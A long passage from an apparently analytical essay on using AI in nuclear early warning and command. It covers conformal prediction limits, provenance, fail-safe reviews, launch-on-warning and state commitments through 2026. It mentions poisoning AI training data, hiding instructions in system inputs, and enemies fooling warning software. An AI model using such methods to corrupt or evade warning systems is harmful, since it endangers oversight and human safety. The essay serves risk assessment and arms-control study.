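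Engineers can also design software to refer unfamiliar inputs to a person. They add a separate calculation of how much an input differs from the training examples, and when the difference exceeds a set limit, the software labels the input "unfamiliar" instead of choosing a category. The model's own confidence score is a poor substitute, since it stayed high under heavy simulated cloud in the tests on satellite images. Abstention makes a model more predictable by replacing some of its wrong answers with requests for human help.

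In peacetime this adds little work. NORAD's officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, so a limit that flagged 1 per cent of such events would have given them about 15 extra cases that year. In a war, with new missiles, decoys and damaged sensors, the same limit might flag 100 of 200 tracks within minutes, and staff would lose the software's help when they had the most work.

Someone must also decide in advance what an abstention means. If officers treat "unfamiliar" as "no attack", an enemy could get a strange-looking missile past them. If they treat it as an alarm, an enemy could cause false alarms by flying something odd. A sensible middle course is to take only reversible precautions while people examine the original data, but this works only if they can interpret it in time.

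### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction quantifies this kind of caution. The software gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. It makes a firm judgement when the set has only one answer, and in effect abstains when the set includes both "launch" and "no launch".

Engineers start with n labelled examples that they did not use in training, called the calibration set. They give each example a score that is high when the model finds the correct label implausible. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to that label. Let α be the error rate they are willing to accept. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the threshold, where

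k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new input, the software includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and an α of 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.97, the set includes every label to which the model gives at least 3 per cent. An image rated 99 per cent "launch" gets only that label, but an image rated 90 per cent "launch" gets both labels.

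The proof needs only one assumption about the data, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines cases as exchangeable if every possible order of them is equally likely. If the new case is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions, so it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 990. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces larger, less useful sets.

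A wartime missile launch is not exchangeable with peacetime launches. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that violations of exchangeability are "all too common" and that the resulting prediction sets can mislead. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) adds that cases linked in time or space can violate it. Ten images of the same sunlit cloud, for example, are linked in this way and do not count as ten separate cases.

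The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, so the sets could contain the right answer for 99.5 per cent of liquid-fuelled space rockets but only 50 per cent of missiles from mobile launchers.

| Mix of launches | Share of sets that contain the right answer |
|---|---|
| Peacetime: 99% space rockets, 1% mobile missiles | 99% |
| Wartime: half of each | 75% |

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this effect on real images. The guarantee held for familiar test data but failed when the researchers changed only the proportions of the labels. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that where coverage failed catastrophically, the gap between the old and new score distributions ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

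For nuclear attacks, the guarantee would be nearly worthless even without a shift, because a program that always answered "no attack" would easily exceed 99 per cent. Engineers can instead require 99 per cent coverage for each label separately, but this takes at least 99 calibration examples of each, and there are no examples of attacks. The method could then meet the requirement only by including "attack" in every set, so an officer could never use it to rule out an attack.

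Engineers can partly remedy this by recalibrating the software with labelled data from the new situation. Some newer methods need only unlabelled data, which a war would supply, but the opening minutes of an attack would supply very little. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives upper limits on how much coverage can change after a shift. Such limits are generally informative only if someone can estimate how large the shift might be, and nobody can do so for the change from peace to nuclear war. Conformal prediction is therefore a good tool for routine launch detection, where archives contain plenty of labelled cases, but a poor one for recognising an attack.

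### Records of where data came from

Some errors begin in the data, so engineers can attach a history to each item that shows which sensor or person produced it, when, and who has changed it since. A digital signature can reveal later tampering. Software could then use the history to reject simulated data in the live system, give less weight to a ten-year-old target record, or remove everything from a source that turned out to be corrupt.

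*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which participants faced attacks on AI decision-support tools. Many feared that an enemy had poisoned the data, especially when a single system merged all the data. Some proposed going back to the last trusted dataset, but others asked whether this was technically possible. Engineers would need to know when the corruption began and retrain any model that had learned from the corrupt data, and the retraining could take far longer than a crisis allows.

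Keeping such records takes a lot of staff time where data is still entered into old databases by hand. An entry can also be wrong even when its history is complete. For example, no one could have discovered the school from the age of the Minab target record.

Agahi suggests using AI to look for patterns in sensor readings that indicate faulty equipment. This use is attractive because many past false alarms had technical causes and engineers can usually check whether a part is broken. The software should only prompt an inspection, though. If it could silence a sensor, a mistake might hide a real attack.

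### A warning channel without AI

Governments could also keep one complete channel that carries sensor data to officers without a trained model filtering, merging or ranking it. Officers could use it to catch a model's mistakes, much as they used direct sensor data in 1980 to catch NORAD's false missile counts. They would then have less need to explain or predict the model's behavior, though doing so would be no easier.

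The benefit depends on the rule for combining the channels. Suppose the AI channel detects 99 per cent of attacks and the conventional one 95 per cent, and their misses are independent. At least one channel will detect an attack 99.95 per cent of the time, but both will detect it only about 94 per cent of the time. An alarm from either channel could be enough to start bombers' engines, but any irreversible action should require alarms from both, along with the usual confirmation by independent sensors.

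Officers would have to maintain two systems, one with AI and one without, and stay in practice on both. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who rely on automation lose skills and may panic when it fails. Designers also have to check for AI at every step from sensor to display, because a display without AI will not show a track that a learned filter inside the radar has already deleted.

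Checking the model against a conventional channel works worst for the threats that make AI most attractive. If only the model can detect a stealthy missile, the conventional channel won't confirm the model's warning whether it is real or false, so officers can't use the lack of confirmation to judge whether the missile exists.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a US Air Force memorandum of 1958. Bombers could take off on an alert, but their crews would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so the bombers turned back if communications failed. Warning software has no equally safe way to fail, because the absence of a warning might mean a missed attack.

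The United States is the only country known to have carried out two comprehensive failsafe reviews. An independent commission did the first between 1990 and 1992. The evidence suggests it led to at least one change, when the Navy added coded controls to its submarine-launched Trident missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second in a law for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review's aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022).

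Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results of the second review, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. The organisation had pressed for the review, so it is probably better informed. Neither source says what, if anything, the reviewers recommended about AI.

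The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take AI into account. These would cover nuclear command, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, because AI used in any of these areas can shape what leaders believe. Each government can conduct its review without negotiating a treaty or revealing secrets to an enemy. Reviewers could ask what data a model was trained on, whether anyone can explain its outputs, and how it performs in unfamiliar situations.

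Reviews as infrequent as the American ones would not keep up with changes in AI models. The first and second rounds began thirty years apart, or slightly more, and a model that engineers retrained annually would have changed about thirty times in that period. A major update should probably trigger a smaller review. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a government has fixed the problems that reviewers found. France shows that some openness is possible. Its published defence code describes separate chains for keeping nuclear weapons secure and for using them, and the government reports to parliament on these controls.

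### A framework for assessing risk

Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to use AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a framework based on three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a generative model produces made-up information when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system in known ways, such as corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in its inputs, to see how the software and its operators respond.

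The first and third tests concern data and predictability, while the second checks whether people catch the errors that remain. The framework includes little on whether anyone can explain an output. Hays would add a requirement for explainability, along with independent audits, and warns that companies' trade secrets and excessive compartmentalisation are obstacles.

Under the proposal, five bodies, including Strategic Command and the agency responsible for the warhead stockpile, would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. Strategic Command understands the operations best, but it also wants the new tools, so it would be judging its own purchases. A fail-safe review by outsiders could correct for this. The proposal does not set a standard that systems must meet, but officials could add a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, as an article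 in War on the Rocks advocates.

### Incident reports and exercises

Sharing reports of wrong outputs and near misses would help with both data and predictability. For example, if one command found that its software mistook a new commercial rocket for a missile, it could warn everyone who uses related software to watch for the error, and developers would gain a rare example for training. The Federation of American Scientists recommends channels for such reports between the government, AI companies, weapons laboratories and military operators. Wehsener and colleagues suggest copying the centres through which companies already share information about cyberattacks.

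Secrecy limits how much anyone can share about errors, and a leaked report would show an enemy how to fool the system. Officers also need protection from punishment, because reprimands like the one Petrov received for logbook mistakes discourage honest reports. Even a perfect reporting system would miss errors that nobody noticed.

Exercises can give staff experience that real operations rarely provide. A commander might run a simulated crisis in which the software reports an attack that the radars do not show, then another in which it correctly detects an attack that officers are inclined to dismiss. Both matter because staff who only practise catching the software's mistakes may learn to ignore it. These exercises supplement other ways of reducing over-reliance, but they cannot make the software more accurate.

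Participants in the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues already tended to distrust AI tools and had more confidence in human sources. They were still willing to leave the tools on in a crisis, partly to see how well they performed. Some would test the systems during a crisis but not use them. Officers probably could not keep testing separate from use while an alarming assessment was on the screen. An AI specialist suggested a clearer rule, under which the software may propose ideas for people to verify, but its output may not count as verification of ideas they already have.

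### Dropping launch on warning

The safeguards so far are meant to make a few minutes of data more reliable or to catch errors in them. A government could also stop making irreversible decisions on such data. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop report recommends comparing any AI proposal with simpler technology and with changes in doctrine that might achieve the same benefit at lower risk. Decision time is an obvious example. Better data fusion might give a president two more minutes, but a plan to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded would give far longer. It would also leave time to recognize a false alarm, since within about half an hour it would be clear that nothing had landed.

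The two main ways for a government to make this change are to keep its missiles in silos but plan to ride out an attack, or to retire them so that it has no silo missiles to lose by waiting. Lin says that eliminating such vulnerable forces would clearly reduce the risk from false warnings, but he takes no position on whether the United States should do it.

Both changes make errors less dangerous, though neither improves the data or makes a model more explainable or predictable. Warnings would still be useful, because bombers could take off and leaders could move to safer places, and both steps are reversible. By Lin's conditions, launch detection would become a much better task for AI, with lower stakes, more time for review and a way to limit the damage from a mistake.

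Supporters of launch on warning argue that the option deters attacks. Suppose a country has 400 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an enemy needs two warheads to be confident of destroying each missile. If the country might launch on warning, the enemy could end up using 800 warheads on empty silos. If the country will certainly wait, those 800 warheads would destroy 400 that would otherwise hit the enemy, and the enemy's leaders might think that worthwhile in a desperate crisis. Retiring the missiles creates a different weakness, since the enemy would have only a few submarine and bomber bases to attack instead of hundreds of silos. Even without silos, there would be some pressure to act quickly, because an attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation.

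Critics can reply with the same numbers. If the country also has 500 warheads on submarines at sea, an enemy that destroyed the silos would still face 500 warheads instead of 900. Leaders who are not deterred by 500 warheads are unlikely to be deterred by 900. Launching the silo missiles would not stop the incoming warheads either. A government can reduce the threat to its command system with protected communications and clear succession plans. Hays makes the related argument that a credible ability to retaliate depends more on redundancy and resilience than on fast reactions.

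A plan to wait might also weaken deterrence less than its opponents fear, because an enemy could never be sure that a president would stick to it. For the same reason, it would do little to reassure an enemy who worries about a hasty launch. Retiring the missiles is more convincing, since satellites can observe silos, but much harder to undo.

The disagreement over launch on warning depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure. One is the yearly chance that the policy leads to a mistaken launch. The other is the amount by which giving it up would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate attack. If the two wars would be equally bad, giving up the policy is safer when the first probability is greater than the second. Adding AI that officers cannot check probably raises the chance of a mistaken launch, which strengthens the case for giving up the policy, while AI that actually reduces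 false alarms weakens that case.

AI could also undermine the critics' reply by making submarines easier to find, which Lin describes as a possible result of combining AI with advanced sensors. A country that had given up its silos would then have few forces it could safely hold back, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable feared that such states might feel compelled to use their weapons before losing them. Nuclear powers with few or no submarines at sea already have less to fall back on, so waiting would be riskier for them than for the United States.

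## What states have promised and what remains disputed

A government can adopt most safeguards on its own, but a false alarm from an adversary's warning software could still start a war that destroys both countries. This is the main reason to seek commitments between states. So far, the nuclear-armed states have promised little beyond human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and they disagree about how much that promise covers.

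### National and joint promises

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly made nearly the same promise that year. They repeated their commitment to "human control and involvement" for such actions after the change of government in Washington, in an *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered to a UN committee on behalf of all three on 31 October 2025.

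The word "informing" makes this promise unusually broad, since a satellite alert, a merged radar picture and a list of strike options all inform a president's decision. But the promise covers only "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues note that states have not yet clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. The promise is also a statement of policy, which each government can change on its own.

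Congress put a narrower version into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists the working of weapons systems, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These concern weapons and orders, not the warning and advice that come before them. The section sets no penalty and requires no test.

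On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers only the decision itself, so a president could order a launch after reading an entirely automated assessment without breaking the promise.

Later understandings between the United States and China are vaguer. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems when they met in Washington in September 2026. After that summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions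 made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this appeared in no written statement from the talks. "Military decisions" could include judging a missile warning, but without a text nobody can hold either side to that reading.

On 19 October 2026, Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also reaffirmed India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That policy is probably better protection against a false alarm than India's promise about AI, if India would really wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating.

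### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had drafted. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

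The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, and to rule out systems that initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Governments may volunteer details of how they do this. The resolution is not legally binding.

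Its preamble goes further on the data problem than the other official texts. In it, the Assembly expresses concern that biases in training data and algorithm design, along with malfunctions and intrusions, could lead to "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs". But the numbered paragraphs do not address this concern or require anyone to check training data, explain an output or test a system.

Switzerland abstained even on that paragraph, though it voted for the resolution as a whole. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate objects that the wording mixes general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. This is fair as regards malfunctions, since an ordinary chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. The delegate also thought the text might imply that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. That objection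 seems less fair, because the paragraph refers to misleading "understandings" as well as outputs, which allows for cases where a person believes the output and acts on it.

France, Britain and the United States said they voted no because the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The text mentions AI's usefulness mainly for disarmament and omits any benefits for warning or command. But it would not have stopped the three governments from using AI in their warning systems, so this is a rather weak reason to oppose a principle they say they already follow. The resolution also goes further than their own promise, which may have mattered more. It applies to whole systems, not only to critical actions, and asks governments to publish how they keep control. RSIS suggests that nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding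 text can create.

The American vote was also part of a wider change in US policy on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

According to RSIS, Russia objected to the forum, considering a General Assembly debate premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the matter among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks outside the command systems and ignored differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose about them. Pakistan's first complaint has some substance. Su and colleagues warn that conventional weapons using AI could attack nuclear command infrastructure, and a resolution about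 AI inside that infrastructure does little to address that risk.

Some governments sympathetic to the resolution found it too weak. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during negotiations, and asked for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence. Switzerland said the resolution did not account for the specific issues involved in ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

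### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, and its members normally meet every five years to review it. At the conference in April and May 2026, proposals that humans must keep control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and that a later draft omitted it. If this is right, the United States, France and Britain were willing to accept some international text on the subject a few months after voting against the General Assembly's text.

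The conference then failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Besides AI, members argued about the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Adopting the weakened draft would not have committed them to anything on AI in nuclear command. These conferences decide by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a paragraph that everyone else accepts.

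A more recent text has wider coverage but less influence on nuclear-armed states. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that they warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command, control and communications, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

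Naming early warning explicitly in a promise is useful because governments define nuclear command differently. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, while in China the term refers primarily to software and applications for technical command-and-control systems. The same promise about "command, control and communications" could therefore cover a warning satellite in the United States but not in China.

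Some states that want to abolish nuclear weapons are uneasy about the formula of human control, because treating a machine's decision as the danger may make a human's decision to use nuclear weapons look acceptable. In its explanation of vote, Zimbabwe (2025) stressed that it had supported the General Assembly's resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons. The drafters tried to meet this worry by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee and by stating that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. The parties to the ban treaty also called for human control while demanding an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons. With these qualifications, the formula gives little legal or moral cover for nuclear use. But leaders can quote "human control" without them and then treat the problem of AI as solved.

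### How far the commitments reach

The table compares the texts on the points that matter for AI used in warning and advice.

| Commitment | Force | Does it cover warning and advice? | Data, explanation or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2022; joint US, British and French statements | National policy | Yes, where the action is "critical" | No specific duty |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | US law, as a statement of policy | Not expressly | No specific duty |
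| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political statement | No | None |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not legally binding | Yes, if "command, control and communications" includes them | Concern about training data and misleading outputs, but no duty |
| India's UN statement, October 2026 | National position | No | None |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, in Bessent's account | Unwritten | Possibly | None reported |
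| Ban treaty conference, December 2026 | Does not bind nuclear-armed states | Early warning expressly | None reported |

Diplomats know about the subjects missing from states' promises. At a forum before the ban treaty conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto said that the outputs of AI systems depend heavily on the quality of the available data and the context of use, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). However, governments find it much easier to agree on who gives the order to use nuclear weapons than on how to test a classified program.

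A promise about the launch decision also restricts states little, since it leaves them free to use AI at every earlier step. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast data streams. This broad statement about a large organisation does not establish that a trained model assesses missile warnings, but the United States could use one for that purpose and still keep its promises to China.

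Even the broader Western promise does not require the people involved to have independent evidence or enough time to use it, so a state would keep the promise even if an officer hurriedly approved a merged picture.

### Why an automated threat might be useful

Governments may also have a reason to weaken human control over the launch decision itself. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, which may make the threat more credible.

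Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 units of value from seizing some territory and to lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of war is above about 1 per cent. It would therefore attack if it thought a human leader had a 0.5 per cent chance of carrying out a nuclear threat, but not if it thought an automatic system had a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The automatic system would deter the attack, but it might also start a war by mistake.

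Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) tested automated nuclear threats in *Out of the Loop*, using survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. The scenario was a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Automating the threats could make them more credible and make participants more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

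The inclusion of members of parliament makes the result more interesting than an ordinary opinion poll, but answering a survey is very different from governing in a nuclear crisis. A real adversary would also have to believe that the system was automatic. Some of the added credibility might disappear because an outsider could not distinguish a machine that will certainly launch from one with a hidden off switch. The experiments also concern automated launch and provide little evidence about software that advises people. They are best read as evidence that a government could be tempted to break the promise that seems easiest to keep, or at least to stay vague about it.

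### The verification problem

Herbert Lin argues that states could not verify limits on AI in each other's nuclear systems. This is plausible because software is harder to inspect than the weapons covered by older arms control. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count bombers, but a computer looks the same whether it runs written rules or a trained model. A government that showed inspectors its program could install a different one the day after they left. It would also be teaching an adversary how to fool its warning system.

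Human control is even harder to inspect. An inspector could confirm that a warning centre has a workstation where an officer can approve the system's output. To find out whether officers ever disagree with that output, the inspector would need years of records that no government is likely to share.

The difficulty of verifying limits on AI is a strong argument against a treaty that depends on detecting violations, but a weaker one against promises that governments have their own reasons to keep. A mistaken launch would be a catastrophe for the country that made it, so a government gains nothing from secretly using a warning model that it knows to be unreliable. But it may not know that the model is unreliable, or may accept the risk because it thinks a rival is moving faster. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could push states to integrate more AI or to adopt launch on warning.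 Without verification, a government that kept its promise could not reassure a suspicious rival.

### Definitions and standards

Agreement on terms would be a modest start. Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found little clarity in national positions on human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "meaningful" human control. On-the-loop usually means a system can act by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Two governments could both promise human control even if one means that nothing happens until an officer acts and the other means that an officer has thirty seconds to object.

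In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, Deen reports that SIPRI researcher Vladislav Chernavskikh suggests nuclear-weapon states first formally recognise the principle and then spell out what it means for nuclear weapons. SIPRI's report adds that rival states could identify specific features of AI systems that they consider destabilising. It also calls for principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing, supported by technical standards.

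Unlike the existing promises, such standards could deal directly with data and predictability. States could agree, for example, that different people must write a model's training and test scenarios, or that officers must always be able to see the original sensor data. They could publish these rules without revealing the results. But a standard cannot supply missing evidence, and software that judges an enemy's intentions might never meet an honest standard.

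### A moratorium

In that case, it may be sensible not to use the software. Alice Saltini, who later worked with Pan to propose a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, called in 2023 for a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making. A moratorium deals with all three limits because nobody has to explain, predict or find data for a model that is not in use. It would also relieve officials of the pressure to approve a tool just because a rival might have it.

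A broad moratorium faces serious objections. States would have to give up software that might reduce false alarms, and they would have to agree on where decision-making begins. If they chose the first satellite detection, the ban might cover useful filters on single sensors. If they chose the president's conference, a model could still shape everything the president hears. States could also get around the ban through systems shared with conventional forces, and no government could confirm that the others had complied.

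A narrower version looks more practical. Each government could declare that, for a fixed number of years, it will not use trained models to judge whether an adversary intends a nuclear attack or to recommend a nuclear response. These tasks have the least data and the weakest tests, so the government would give up little that it could show to be reliable. It could still use models for launch detection and maintenance under ordinary standards. Verification would remain impossible, but officials and legislators at home would have a definite commitment to enforce.

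### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, favours them for AI in nuclear command, together with shared technical standards and enforceable agreements. He points out in Deen's article that adversaries have agreed before on rules that served their common interest in survival.

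In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before test launches of their long-range ballistic missiles. Each side can check the other's notices by using satellites to detect whether a missile rises from the announced place. A notice gives officers evidence from outside their own sensors and gives developers of warning software a correctly labelled training example. Extending notification to more countries and more kinds of missile would improve both human judgement and training data without requiring anyone to reveal code.

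Governments could use incident channels in a similar way. If a software fault caused one side to raise its alert level, a quick message might persuade the other not to raise its own in response. The receiving side might suspect a trick, so the message would be more convincing if the sender also visibly returned its forces to normal.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to go further by reporting regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and allowing independent audits. He also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to escalation, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Reporting is the easiest of these measures to start with because each government can decide how much to disclose, but rivals may doubt the reports for that reason. Auditors would need access to secret systems, so they would probably have to be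 the country's own citizens with security clearances, like the members of a fail-safe review.

Most of this requires governments to talk to each other, which they have rarely done. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February. The dialogue on AI announced later that month gives Washington and Beijing a starting point, but a channel for AI incidents will help with nuclear warning only if the officers responsible for it are allowed to use the channel.
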